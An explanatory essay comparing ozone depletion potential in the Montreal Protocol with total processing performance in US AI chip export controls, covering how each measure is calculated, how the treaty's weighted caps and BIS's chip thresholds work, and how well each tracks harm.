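# Ozone depletion potential and total processing performance: two ways to measure what a rule limits

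## What each rule limits and how the comparison is made

Governments have written ozone depletion potential (ODP) and total processing performance (TPP) into law as stand-ins for harm. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which countries agreed to limit, and later to stop making, chemicals that thin the ozone layer, uses ODP. A gas's ODP is the ozone loss that a given mass of it causes, divided by the loss that the same mass of a reference gas, CFC-11, causes. United States export controls on computer chips for artificial intelligence (AI) use TPP, which is a chip's peak arithmetic speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The treaty caps total tonnes, weighted by ODP, while the American rules mostly set a threshold for each chip.

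### Chlorine, bromine and the 1987 list

Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, which begins about six miles up, and it absorbs ultraviolet B radiation, a cause of skin cancer and genetic damage, according to LibreTexts' *Stratospheric Ozone and Ozone Depletion*. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that react with almost nothing near the ground. That made them safe to put in a refrigerator. It also means that they last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, a climb that can take 2 to 5 years by the account in Infoplease's *Ozone FAQ*. There, ultraviolet light knocks a chlorine atom off the molecule, and the loose atom starts a cycle of two reactions:

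Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, the chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen. In the second, a free oxygen atom removes that oxygen atom from the chlorine, which can then react with another ozone molecule. According to Infoplease, one chlorine atom destroys more than 100,000 ozone molecules.

The cycle pauses when the chlorine is in a "reservoir" gas, mainly hydrogen chloride or chlorine nitrate, which does not destroy ozone directly. According to *Twenty Questions* (2022), from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), reactions on the surfaces of polar stratospheric clouds turn the reservoir gases into chlorine monoxide (ClO), which destroys ozone again. These clouds need extreme cold, which is why the worst losses occur over Antarctica.

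Bromine drives similar cycles and destroys more ozone per atom than chlorine. An undated Infoplease page gives a factor of 40, which is best taken as a rough estimate. Bromine reaches the stratosphere in halons, which are gases used to put out fires, and in the pesticide methyl bromide.

The gases differ greatly in how much harm a tonne of each can do. Some carry more chlorine than others, and some carry bromine. Some also break down before they reach the ozone layer. The refrigerant HCFC-22, for example, contains a hydrogen atom, so most of it breaks down in the lower atmosphere. The annexes to the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) assign an ozone depletion potential (ODP) of 1.0 to CFC-11, 10 to halon-1301 and 0.055 to HCFC-22, so a tonne of the halon counts as ten tonnes of CFC-11, and a tonne of HCFC-22 counts as 55 kilograms of it.

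The parties began in 1987 with the eight chemicals in the treaty's Annex A, which are five CFCs with ODPs from 0.6 to 1.0 and three halons with ODPs of 3, 6 and 10. A customs list that the parties adopted in Nairobi in 1991 gives a fair picture of the products that contained these chemicals. It covers car and truck air conditioners, refrigerators and freezers, aerosol sprays other than medical ones, portable fire extinguishers, insulation boards and pipe covers, and pre-polymers, which are ingredients for plastics and foams.

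The treaty's preamble sets out to control total global emissions, but its limits apply to each country's production and consumption (production plus imports minus exports). This is presumably because a government can audit a factory more easily than it can measure leaks from millions of refrigerators. The first limit on CFCs capped each country's weighted total at its 1986 level.

### What AI chips do, and the harm that BIS names

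A large AI model is a very long list of numbers called parameters. To answer a question, a computer turns the text into numbers, multiplies them by the parameters and adds up the results, layer after layer. To train the model, the computer does the same over an enormous body of text, compares each prediction with what came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. An AI accelerator is a processor that specialises in this arithmetic, with thousands of small units that multiply and add at the same time and fast memory close by to supply them with numbers.

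One accelerator is too slow to train a very large model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, a piece of text about the size of a short word. A model with a trillion parameters that learns from ten trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. A chip that sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 1,900 years. Ten thousand such chips would take about 70 days if they shared the work perfectly. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a trade-law firm's summary of a US rule of January 2025, also treats large clusters of chips as necessary for training the most advanced models.

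Answering a question with a finished model takes far less arithmetic than training it, but running the model still takes many chips. A trillion parameters at two bytes each fill two terabytes, several times the fast memory on any single accelerator, so a group of chips has to hold the model jointly. A service with millions of users needs many such groups. The chips also have to read parameters from memory again for each new token. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can do this, often limits the speed of an answer more than arithmetic does, and TPP does not measure it.

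The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), or BIS, is the US Commerce Department agency that writes export controls. It described its first AI chip controls, issued in October 2022, as critical for limiting the development of weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance. BIS reasoned that a state that trains advanced AI on these chips can use it to improve the design and use of such weapons. It said that China in particular sought the chips to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies.

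The stated harms have shifted somewhat since then. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect in November 2026, gives as examples more effective weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and cyber-disruption, theft of algorithms, and weaponised disinformation. (Under an executive order, this rule uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence"; the chips are of the same kind.) The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the start of that year, also includes some conditions meant to keep the destination country's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States.

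The controls cover Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5, the American list of countries under an arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) names China, Belarus, Cuba, Iran and North Korea among them. The controls also cover companies headquartered in these places, wherever they operate.

These statements of purpose from an agency describe a different sort of harm from ozone loss. A molecule of CFC-12 does the same damage whoever releases it, because the gas lasts long enough to mix through the whole atmosphere. The harm from a chip depends on who uses it and for what. BIS recognizes this in the November rule, which exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks which products or posts to show online shoppers and social media users. A chip running that software has the same TPP as it would in a weapons laboratory.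 Since the rules deal with the user and the use in separate clauses, it is fairer to judge TPP by how well it ranks chips in the hands of the same restricted user.

### A weight in a capped sum and a line for each product

ODP and TPP are measures: ways of getting a number out of a product. What the law then does with the number is a separate choice, the choice of instrument. Under the Protocol the number serves as a weight inside a capped sum. Suppose, for illustration, that a country's cap for the CFC group stands at 150 ODP tonnes, meaning tonnes multiplied by ODP:

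- 100 tonnes of CFC-12 × 1.0, plus 100 tonnes of CFC-113 × 0.8, makes 180 ODP tonnes.
- The country must shed 30 ODP tonnes, from either gas or from both.

The usual American instrument is a threshold, a line that changes a product's legal treatment when the product crosses it. In January 2026 BIS drew one at 21,000 TPP for exports to China and Macau. Take two chips that differ only in their scores and meet the rule's other conditions:

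- A chip with 20,000 TPP falls below the line, and BIS considers the export application case by case.
- A chip with 22,000 TPP falls above it, and BIS starts from a presumption that it will refuse.

A cap on a total and a threshold for each product create different incentives even if the measure behind them is perfect. Under a cap, every ODP tonne counts, so a producer that cuts its tonnes by one per cent uses one per cent less of its allowance. Under a threshold, a small change in a product's TPP has no effect unless it moves the product across it, and then the treatment changes all at once. The threshold also takes no account of quantity, so one chip with 20,000 TPP and ten thousand such chips fall on the same side.

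Either measure can be used to limit individual items or a total, although each is usually used for only one of these. A legislature could ban every gas with an ODP above 0.5, and it could cap the total TPP that leaves the country. American rules now use TPP in both ways. The January 2026 rule sets a threshold of 21,000 for each chip. It also limits the total by requiring the exporter to show that the aggregate TPP it sends to China and Macau will be no more than half of what it has shipped to American customers in the same product.

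Under the November rule, suppliers need a licence when they know that a data centre, or a linked set of them, will provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies from the restricted countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end AI chips, so 12,000,000 TPP is about 760 chips.

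It is easy to mistake a fault in a rule for a fault in the measure it uses, or the reverse. Suppose a manufacturer reduces a chip from 22,000 TPP to 20,900. The chip loses five per cent of its arithmetic speed, and the export application moves from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. TPP measures the change in speed accurately, and the disproportionate change in treatment comes from the threshold between the two figures. Under a cap on total TPP, the same reduction would have let the exporter ship about five per cent more chips.

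Suppose the manufacturer instead leaves TPP unchanged and doubles the memory bandwidth, so that a large model running on the chip answers questions much faster. Neither a line nor a cap in TPP would reflect the change, and this time the measure is at fault. (The January rule limits memory bandwidth separately, to 6,500 gigabytes a second.) An ODP that is too low for some gas would be the same kind of fault, and it would carry over into any law that relied on it.

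### Two tests for a measure

A measure resists gaming if nobody can lower its number without lowering the harm. Partial cases are the common ones, so proportions matter. Write m for the measured number and h for the harm before a change, and m′ and h′ for the same quantities afterwards. The change is gaming when

m′/m < h′/h,

that is, when a smaller share of the number remains than of the harm. A redesign that leaves a chip with 60 per cent of its TPP and 90 per cent of its usefulness for training military models is gaming by this definition. It may also be perfectly legal, and the designer may have had other reasons for it. Neither point affects the definition.

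The definition allows for the changes that a rule is meant to produce. If a manufacturer replaces a tonne of CFC-12 with a tonne of HCFC-22, the measured number falls to 5.5 per cent of what it was. If the ODP is right, the ozone loss falls to about 5.5 per cent too. The weights exist to encourage this substitution. A chip maker that sells a restricted customer a product with half the TPP and half the practical speed has likewise made the kind of change the rule is meant to produce. Smuggling mostly reflects on enforcement, because gas or chips that never appear in the records would escape any measure equally.

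A measure tracks harm if equal values mean roughly equal harm. For the chemicals, harm means ozone loss, which scientists can estimate for each gas. For the chips, nobody can observe how much a single one contributes to a weapon or a cyber-attack, so the closest workable substitute is how much it adds to a restricted user's ability to train and run large models. This substitute leaves out the other factors that determine whether such a model does damage.

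A measure can track harm poorly without giving producers anything to exploit, and the Protocol's annexes contain an example. Some entries cover a family of isomers, molecules with the same atoms in different arrangements, and give a range of ODPs for the family. HCFC-235 has nine isomers, with estimates from 0.03 to 0.52. The parties agreed to use the highest value in such a range, so an isomer whose real ODP is 0.03 is counted at 0.52, about seventeen times its real value. Producers can't exploit this error because it only ever makes the number larger. They could exploit a score that is too low for a harmful product, once someone can make that product and customers will accept it in place of the old one.

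## How an ozone depletion potential is calculated and revised

Donald Wuebbles, an atmospheric scientist at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, developed the ozone depletion potential in the early 1980s. Scientists could already simulate what a gas would do to the ozone layer, but the result depended on how much of the gas they assumed the world would release and on which computer model they used. Wuebbles compared each gas's effect on ozone with that of an equal mass of CFC-11. This removes the dependence on the assumed quantity and cancels some of the model's error, because a model that exaggerates the damage from one chlorine compound will usually exaggerate the damage from another.

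### A ratio at steady state

OzonAction's *Ozone Depleting Potential (ODP) of Refrigerants* takes its formal definition from a 1995 report by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). An ODP is the "integrated change in total ozone per unit mass emission" of a gas, divided by the same quantity for CFC-11. "Integrated" means added up over all the years in which the gas affects ozone. (OzonAction is the branch of the United Nations Environment Programme, UNEP, that helps developing countries comply with the treaty.)

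The same ratio is easier to picture with constant emissions. If factories release 1,000 tonnes of a gas every year, the amount in the air grows until natural processes also destroy 1,000 tonnes a year, and then stays level. That level equals the yearly release multiplied by the gas's lifetime, the average time a molecule survives. *Summary of Abundances, Lifetimes, ODPs, REs, GWPs, and GTPs* (Burkholder, Hodnebrog and colleagues, 2022) gives lifetimes of 52 years for CFC-11, 102 for CFC-12 and 11.6 for HCFC-22, so the atmosphere would end up holding 52,000 tonnes of CFC-11, 102,000 tonnes of CFC-12 or 11,600 tonnes of HCFC-22.

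A steady-state ODP is the ratio of the ozone losses at these levels. Adding up the ozone loss from a single puff of each gas until it is gone gives the same ratio if ozone loss is proportional to the amount of gas, which is a good approximation for small additions.

### Simulation and formula

Researchers can calculate the ratio with a computer model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and simulates the winds, sunlight and chemical reactions in each one. They run the model once without any extra gas, once with a steady release of CFC-11 and once with a steady release of the same mass of the other gas, each time until the ozone level stabilizes. The ODP is the ozone loss caused by the other gas divided by the loss caused by CFC-11. This method accounts for the height at which each gas breaks up and for how its products react with other chemicals in the air, but it is slow, and the result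 depends on how well the model reproduces the real stratosphere.

The other method, which atmospheric scientists call semi-empirical, uses a short formula built from properties of the molecule. For a gas that contains chlorine but no bromine, it is:

ODP = (n / 3) × (f / f₁₁) × (τ / τ₁₁) × (M₁₁ / M)

Here n is the number of chlorine atoms in the molecule, τ is the lifetime, and M is the mass of one molecule. The subscript 11 marks the values for CFC-11, and the 3 is the number of chlorine atoms in CFC-11. The formula includes mass because gases are regulated by the tonne, while the damage depends on the number of chlorine atoms, and a tonne of a light gas contains more molecules than a tonne of a heavy one.

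The remaining term, f, is the fractional release factor, the share of a gas's chlorine that has been released after the gas has spent some years in the stratosphere. Scientists estimate it from air samples collected by balloons and aircraft, comparing how much of the gas remains with how much the air contained when it entered the stratosphere. These measurements replace most of the simulation, although the lifetimes of many gases still come partly from models.

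Lifetimes are also estimated indirectly. Gases that contain hydrogen, such as the HCFCs, break down mainly by reacting with hydroxyl (OH), a short-lived fragment of the water molecule. Scientists can't measure the world's average OH directly, so they infer it from the decline of methyl chloroform, an old solvent tracked at monitoring stations. Burkholder and colleagues take methyl chloroform's overall lifetime as 5.0 years, exclude losses to the ocean and the stratosphere, and get 6.1 years for reaction with OH alone. To estimate the same lifetime for another gas, scientists measure in the laboratory how fast it reacts with OH compared with methyl chloroform, and scale the 6.1 years accordingly.

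The formula counts each bromine atom as 60 chlorine atoms and each iodine atom as about 250. The bromine factor, which is higher than the older rough figure of 40, is large because bromine does not stay long in reservoir gases, so more of it is free to attack ozone at any moment. A halon-1301 molecule has one bromine atom and no chlorine, so it counts as 60 chlorine atoms, 20 times the three in a CFC-11 molecule. Correcting for mass reduces this ratio to about 18, and the lifetime and release terms lower it only slightly more.

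### HCFC-22 worked through

HCFC-22 is the refrigerant that the treaty weights at 0.055. Its lifetime combines three losses that happen side by side. Burkholder and colleagues put the lifetime at 13 years if OH in the lower atmosphere were the only sink, 120 years if the stratosphere were, and 1,174 years if the ocean were. Rates of loss add up, so:

1/13 + 1/120 + 1/1,174 = 1/11.6

The terms of the formula then come out as follows:

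- Chlorine atoms: 1 / 3 = 0.333
- Lifetime: 11.6 / 52 = 0.223
- Molecular mass: 137.4 / 86.5 = 1.59

Their product, 0.118, would be the ODP of HCFC-22 if it released its chlorine in the stratosphere as readily as CFC-11 does. But HCFC-22 is harder to break down, and much of it survives at the heights where most ozone lies. Burkholder and colleagues give an ODP of 0.038, which implies that the fraction of its chlorine that HCFC-22 releases is about a third of the fraction CFC-11 releases over the same period (0.038 / 0.118 = 0.32). The legal value of 0.055 would require a ratio of nearly a half, and it therefore overstates the harm from HCFC-22 by about 45 per cent.

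By the same arithmetic, a gas can last much longer than CFC-11 and still have a lower ODP. CFC-115 survives for 540 years, ten times as long as CFC-11, but its published ODP is 0.45. Without the release term, it would be about 3. The bonds that make CFC-115 last so long also make it release chlorine very slowly in the part of the stratosphere where chlorine does the most damage.

### Legal weights and scientific estimates

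The parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed on the ODPs in its annexes, and a note to Annex A describes them as estimates that "will be reviewed and revised periodically". The WMO and UNEP publish an assessment of the ozone layer every four years, and most editions include recalculated ODPs, so most chemicals now have a legal value and a series of scientific ones.

The 2022 edition is still the latest full assessment. According to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, the final author meeting for the 2026 edition took place in Geneva in July, and the full report will appear at the end of the year, with submission scheduled for 31 December. The International Ozone Commission also treats the 2022 assessment as the most recent in *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026), its press release for the September event.

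The table sets the legal weights beside scientific estimates. The CFC and HCFC figures come from Burkholder and colleagues. The last three rows use OzonAction's compilation of earlier assessments.

| Chemical | Legal ODP | Scientific ODP | Year of assessment | Scientific ÷ legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 2022 | 0.75 |
| CFC-13 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 2022 | 0.30 |
| CFC-113 | 0.8 | 0.82 | 2022 | 1.03 |
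| CFC-114 | 1.0 | 0.53 | 2022 | 0.53 |
| CFC-115 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 2022 | 0.75 |
| HCFC-22 | 0.055 | 0.038 | 2022 | 0.69 |
| HCFC-141b | 0.11 | 0.102 | 2022 | 0.93 |
| HCFC-142b | 0.065 | 0.057 | 2022 | 0.88 |
| Halon-1301 | 10 | 15.2 | 2014 | 1.52 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | 1.1 | 0.72 | 2014 | 0.65 |
| Methyl bromide | 0.6 | 0.66 | 2010 | 1.10 |

Most of the legal weights are too high, which errs on the side of protecting the ozone layer. The weight for CFC-13 is the furthest off. It is one of ten lesser CFCs that all have a legal ODP of 1.0, which looks more like a cautious round number than a value calculated for each gas. The legal weights for the halons are too low, which is the more dangerous error. Halon-1301 does about 50% more damage than its legal weight implies, and scientific estimates for halon-1211 and halon-2402 have been as high as roughly twice their legal weights of 3 and 6.

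Scientific ODP values change partly because estimates for CFC-11, the reference gas, change. The 2014 assessment raised CFC-11's estimated lifetime from 45 to 52 years. That lifetime is in the denominator of every other gas's ODP, so this change alone lowered all of them by about 13 per cent. In OzonAction's compilation, the ODP of HCFC-22 fell from 0.04 to 0.034 between 2010 and 2014, and that of HCFC-141b fell from 0.12 to 0.102, mainly because CFC-11 was now estimated to be more harmful.

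The legal values for some less familiar chemicals may understate the harm. When the annexes give a range for a family of isomers, the highest value applies. As the previous section explained, this can overstate the harm, but it can also understate it if the range is wrong. The family C₂HF₂Cl₃, known as HCFC-122, has three isomers and a legal range of 0.02 to 0.08, but Burkholder and colleagues give a value of 0.17 for one of them. They give 0.124 for one isomer in the HCFC-123 family, against a legal maximum of 0.06. The treaty does not mark either isomer as commercially important, and it gives the HCFC-123 that companies sell its own value of 0.02, so the gap has probably done little harm so far.

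### What a wrong weight does to a capped sum

The treaty's accounting rule, UNEP's *Article 3*, requires countries to use the ODPs written in the annexes, so the newer scientific values have no legal effect on the weighted sum for each group.

A uniform error in a group would not matter much. Most of the caps are a percentage of what a country produced or consumed in a base year, and the same weights apply to both years. Write w for each gas's weight, q for its tonnes this year, B for its tonnes in the base year and c for the permitted share. The limit is then:

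Σ w·q ≤ c × Σ w·B

If every weight in the group were 30 per cent too high, the factor of 1.3 would appear on both sides and cancel, so the country could use the same tonnages as before.

Uneven errors do not cancel. Among the CFCs of Annex A, the weight of CFC-113 is about right, while that of CFC-12 is a third too high. Consider a country that gives up 100 tonnes of CFC-12 and uses 125 tonnes more of CFC-113:

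- By the legal weights, it removes 100 × 1.0 = 100 ODP tonnes and adds 125 × 0.8 = 100, so its total does not change.
- By the 2022 scientific values, it removes 100 × 0.75 = 75 and adds 125 × 0.82 = 102.5, so the ozone loss from this part of its use rises by 37 per cent.

A similar trade is possible among the HCFCs. Two tonnes of HCFC-22 count the same under the law as one tonne of HCFC-141b, but the tonne of HCFC-141b does about a third more damage than the two tonnes of HCFC-22. These calculations show what the legal weights allow, and are not evidence that anyone planned such a swap. CFC-12 was mainly a refrigerant and a spray propellant, and CFC-113 was mainly a solvent, so a refrigerator maker could not replace one with the other. But a country could still have let one industry shrink and another grow.

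Carbon tetrachloride's weight is one of the least accurate in the table, but the error has almost no effect on its limit because the chemical is alone in its group. The halons also have their own group, so their low weights cannot allow more CFCs. Those weights do distort comparisons between groups. A government that used legal ODP tonnes to decide whether to spend money on collecting old halon or old CFC-12 would undervalue the halon, because a tonne of halon-1301 counts as 10 tonnes of CFC-12 in law and about 20 by the scientific values.

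### Time, place and nitrous oxide

Even a correct steady-state ODP doesn't show when ozone loss will occur, because it counts a loss in the year 2400 the same as one next year. For gases whose lifetimes differ from that of CFC-11, the ranking changes considerably with the period over which loss is counted.

The share of a gas's total ozone damage that occurs within T years of its release is roughly 1 − e^(−T/τ), where τ is the gas's atmospheric lifetime, if we ignore the few years it takes to reach the stratosphere. Within 20 years, HCFC-22 has done 82 per cent of its damage and CFC-11 only 32 per cent. The 20-year ODP of HCFC-22 is therefore about 0.038 × 0.82 / 0.32 = 0.10, two and a half times the steady-state figure and nearly double the legal weight. The ODP of CFC-115 falls from 0.45 at steady state to about 0.09 over a century, because most of its chlorine will not yet have been released.

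The right period depends on what the user of the number wants to protect. Someone worried about the deepest Antarctic ozone holes, which came within a few decades of the treaty, had reason to prefer a short period. Over a short period, HCFC-22 was a less attractive replacement for CFC-12 than the legal weights suggested. It was still much better than CFC-12, which has a 20-year ODP of about 0.4, four times that of HCFC-22.

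In *Integrated ozone depletion as a metric for ozone recovery*, Pyle, Keeble and colleagues (2022) credit ODPs with guiding the phase-out of the most damaging gases, but argue that the present period of recovery needs further metrics. An ODP is a ratio, so it is not enough on its own to estimate how much ozone a newly discovered leak will destroy. Integrated ozone depletion is the total loss that an emission causes over time, in absolute terms.

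A single weight also assumes that it does not matter where a gas escapes. That holds for well-mixed gases such as the CFCs, but not for gases that last less than about half a year in the atmosphere. Burkholder and colleagues warn that their figures for these short-lived gases are representative values, probably not valid for every time and place of emission.

If a tropical storm system carries a gas with a lifetime of 23 days, the lifetime of bromoform against sunlight in the lower atmosphere, to the stratosphere in 30 days, about 27 per cent arrives intact. If the gas escapes in a cooler region and takes 180 days, only 0.04 per cent does. Real air takes a mixture of fast and slow routes, so the differences between regions are smaller than this. But a tonne of the gas can still have different ODPs depending on where it is released, and a treaty that counts production gives no basis for choosing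 among them, because the factory may export the gas to another climate. Several short-lived solvents are not in the treaty's annexes.

Nitrous oxide has a reasonably well established ODP, but the treaty doesn't use it. The gas comes mostly from soils, including fertilised farmland, and breaks down in the stratosphere into nitrogen oxides that destroy ozone in a cycle much like chlorine's. The semi-empirical formula gives it an ODP of zero because it contains neither chlorine nor bromine, so researchers have to use simulations to calculate its ODP. Ravishankara and colleagues did this in 2009 and got 0.017. They also found that human emissions of nitrous oxide, weighted by that figure, were the largest of any ozone-depleting gas and would probably remain so through the century.

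Nitrous oxide has an ODP of 0.017, so a tonne of it destroys less than half as much ozone as a tonne of HCFC-22. But people release about ten million tonnes a year, which comes to roughly 170,000 ODP tonnes. Burkholder and colleagues also list 0.017, although they shorten the gas's lifetime from 123 years in the previous assessment to 109.

The ozone depletion potential of nitrous oxide rises as chlorine from CFCs declines. Nitrous oxide forms nitrogen oxides in the stratosphere, which destroy ozone but also bind active chlorine into chlorine nitrate, a reservoir gas. This prevents some of the ozone loss that chlorine would cause. When there is less chlorine to bind, each tonne of nitrous oxide does more net damage. The Montreal Protocol's annexes omit nitrous oxide, which gives it a legal weight of zero, but that is a fault in the list of controlled substances more than in the measure. The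 Protocol's limits on production also suit manufactured refrigerants far better than a gas emitted from fields.

### How the parties change a weight

Article 2(9) of the treaty lets the parties adjust the ODPs in the annexes based on the scientific assessments. A proposal must circulate for at least six months before a meeting. If the parties can't reach consensus, they can adopt it by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. An adjustment binds every party about six months after its formal notification, without national ratification, so an ODP is legally one of the easier things in the treaty to change. Adding a new chemical to the annexes takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

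As far as the records show, the parties have used this power to change an ODP only once. At their seventh meeting, in Vienna in 1995, they lowered the ODP of the pesticide methyl bromide from 0.7 to 0.6. The change appears in a single line at the end of UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. The adjustments of 1997 and 1999 changed dates and allowances but no ODPs, and the five CFCs in Annex A still have their 1987 values. Halon-2402 is a partial exception, because the 1987 text left its ODP to be determined and the parties later set it at 6.0.

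The 1995 change affected only comparisons between methyl bromide and other chemicals. It did not change how much methyl bromide anyone could use, because the chemical is the only one in its annex. A country that used 1,000 tonnes in the base year, 1991, had a baseline of 700 ODP tonnes under the old weight and 600 under the new one. When the cap fell to 75 per cent of the baseline, it was 525 ODP tonnes under the old weight and 450 under the new one, both equal to 750 tonnes of methyl bromide.

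The parties may have avoided changing a weight in a mixed group because doing so would change what each country has to cut. The effect of lowering HCFC-22 to 0.038, for example, would depend on the share of HCFC-22 in a country's baseline. The Ozone Secretariat, which receives countries' reports in metric tonnes and converts them to ODP tonnes, could easily recalculate the totals. The agreements that pay developing countries to phase out HCFCs are harder to rewrite because, as OzonAction notes, they record the permitted maximum in ODP tonnes. The gain from better weights also shrinks as a cap approaches zero, since a cap of zero allows none of any substance, whatever its weight.

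Methyl bromide is a good argument for leaving the treaty's ODPs unchanged. Its lifetime depends on how fast soils and oceans absorb it, which is difficult to measure, so scientific estimates of its ODP have shifted. OzonAction lists 0.37 for 1998, 0.38 for 2002, 0.51 for 2006 and 0.66 for 2010. The 1998 report misprinted the figure as 0.57. Had the parties followed each assessment, they would have cut the weight by more than a third and then raised it to slightly above its original value. In 1997 they acted more directly to reduce the damage by bringing the end of most methyl bromide use in developed countries forward from 2010 to 2005.

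## How the Montreal Protocol adds up weighted chemicals under a cap

An ODP takes legal effect only when a government multiplies a quantity of gas by it. Article 3 of the Montreal Protocol sets out how to do this, and almost every limit in the treaty uses that calculation or a close variant of it. The limits apply to the resulting totals, so the treaty has never given any country a separate allowance for CFC-11 or CFC-12.

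### The calculation in Article 3

Each country makes the calculation every year, once for each group of chemicals in the annexes. In UNEP's current text the steps are:

1. Multiply the tonnes of each chemical produced by that chemical's ODP.
2. Add up the results within the group. The sum is the calculated level of production.
3. Do the same for imports, and again for exports.
4. Add imports to production and subtract exports. The result is the calculated level of consumption.

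The arithmetic has hardly changed since 1987. In UNEP's copy of the original article, the same steps cover only Annex A, and the current article extends them to the annexes that the parties added later. Under the Protocol, "production" means the amount a country makes minus the amount it destroys by approved methods, as McDonald (1989) explained to the US Department of Energy in *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances*.

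A country might make 100 tonnes of CFC-11 and 50 tonnes of CFC-113, import 30 tonnes of CFC-12, and export 20 tonnes of CFC-11.

- Production: 100 × 1.0 + 50 × 0.8 = 140 ODP tonnes
- Imports: 30 × 1.0 = 30 ODP tonnes
- Exports: 20 × 1.0 = 20 ODP tonnes
- Consumption: 140 + 30 − 20 = 150 ODP tonnes

The treaty caps production and consumption separately, so this country has to keep each figure under its own limit. Since 1 January 1993, a country calculating its consumption cannot subtract exports to countries outside the treaty. If the 20 tonnes of CFC-11 went to one of those countries, consumption would be 170 ODP tonnes. Such exports therefore count against the exporter's own consumption limit, which makes it harder for countries outside the treaty to get the gas.

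### Swapping chemicals within a group and between groups

Suppose the same country replaces its 100 tonnes of CFC-11 with 100 tonnes of CFC-115, whose legal ODP is 0.6. It still makes 150 tonnes of gas, but its production falls from 140 to 100 ODP tonnes. It can count this reduction of 40 ODP tonnes towards a required cut. If its cap is still 140 ODP tonnes, it can instead make another 40 tonnes of CFC-11 or about 67 tonnes of CFC-115. In general, a country that gives up one tonne of a chemical with weight w₁ can make w₁/w₂ tonnes of a chemical with weight w₂ in the same group.

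The weights work much like relative prices. If companies will pay $1,000 for the right to use one ODP tonne, the cap adds $1,000 to the cost of a tonne of CFC-11, $800 to a tonne of CFC-113 and $600 to a tonne of CFC-115. Each buyer can decide whether the gas is worth the extra cost, so the government doesn't have to decide whether refrigerators matter more than solvents.

Countries can make this exchange only within a group. Suppose the country also makes 10 tonnes of halon-1301, which counts as 100 ODP tonnes in the halon group. If it stops, its halon total falls by 100 ODP tonnes, but it may not make any more CFC. If halons and CFCs were in the same group, stopping would make room for 100 more tonnes of CFC-11.

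### Why the negotiators weighted the chemicals

The idea of a weighted sum came from the chemistry of ozone depletion. In September 1986 experts from governments and industry met in Leesburg, Virginia, to compare ways of controlling CFCs. UNEP's *Report of the Second Part of the Workshop* (1986) records the closing summary by NASA scientist Robert Watson, who told the delegates that ozone responds only to the total amount of chlorine in the stratosphere, regardless of which gas carried it there or whether that gas had been used as a refrigerant, a solvent or a spray propellant.

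If only the total matters, a rule can limit the total without restricting the mix of chemicals. Two months later the United States proposed such a rule in UNEP's *Revised Draft Protocol on Chlorofluorocarbons Submitted by the US* (1986). Each country would multiply its quantity of each chemical by an "ozone depletion weight" and add up the products. Today's Article 3 has nearly the same wording. The US draft had one total for all the chemicals it covered and would have cut that total by 95 per cent in stages.

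UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) on the April 1987 negotiating session in Geneva gives the ODPs that scientists there recommended and their rough figures for world production in 1985. These figures show why weights are needed, and the last two columns of the table are calculated from them.

| Chemical | ODP | Production, thousand tonnes | Share of tonnes | Share of ODP tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
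| CFC-11 | 1.0 | 340 | 20% | 31% |
| CFC-12 | 1.0 | 440 | 26% | 40% |
| CFC-113 | 0.8 | 160 | 9% | 12% |
| Halon-1301 | 10 | about 10 | 0.6% | 9% |
| Halon-1211 | 3 | about 10 | 0.6% | 3% |
| HCFC-22 | 0.05 | 210 | 12% | 1% |
| Methyl chloroform | 0.1 | 550 | 32% | 5% |

If the cap had counted plain tonnes, the world could have met a one-third cut almost entirely by giving up methyl chloroform, and the total weighted by ozone depletion potential would have fallen by 5 per cent. Halons would have accounted for about one per cent of the capped total, although they made up about 12 per cent of the weighted total.

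Of the chemicals in the table, the 1987 treaty left out HCFC-22 and methyl chloroform, partly because the scientists saw HCFC-22 and similar gases with low ODPs as valuable substitutes for the CFCs.

### Broad or narrow coverage

The delegates argued for most of a year about which chemicals the treaty should cover. UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1986) describes an even split at the December session in Geneva. Half wanted to consider every chemical that might harm ozone, while the other half held that UNEP's Governing Council had authorised a treaty only on fully halogenated CFCs, which contain no hydrogen.

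The European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the European Union, wanted to begin with CFC-11 and CFC-12 and add others once reliable economic data were available. Japan took a similar position at the next session, in Vienna in February 1987. UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) on that session also records that Egypt warned that trying to regulate other substances at the same time could cause delay, and that Argentina asked to cover only the fully halogenated CFCs at first. One expert, by contrast, used figures to argue that regulating CFC-11 and CFC-12 alone would not protect the ozone layer, even with an eventual 95 per cent phase-out.

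Canada suggested a middle course with three lists. A chemical would start on a watch list, move to a second list when its manufacture and use passed 0.5 per cent of a global emission limit, and be controlled once they passed 2 per cent. This would have spared governments a new negotiation for every chemical, but it would have left minor CFCs uncontrolled until their manufacture and use had grown to that level.

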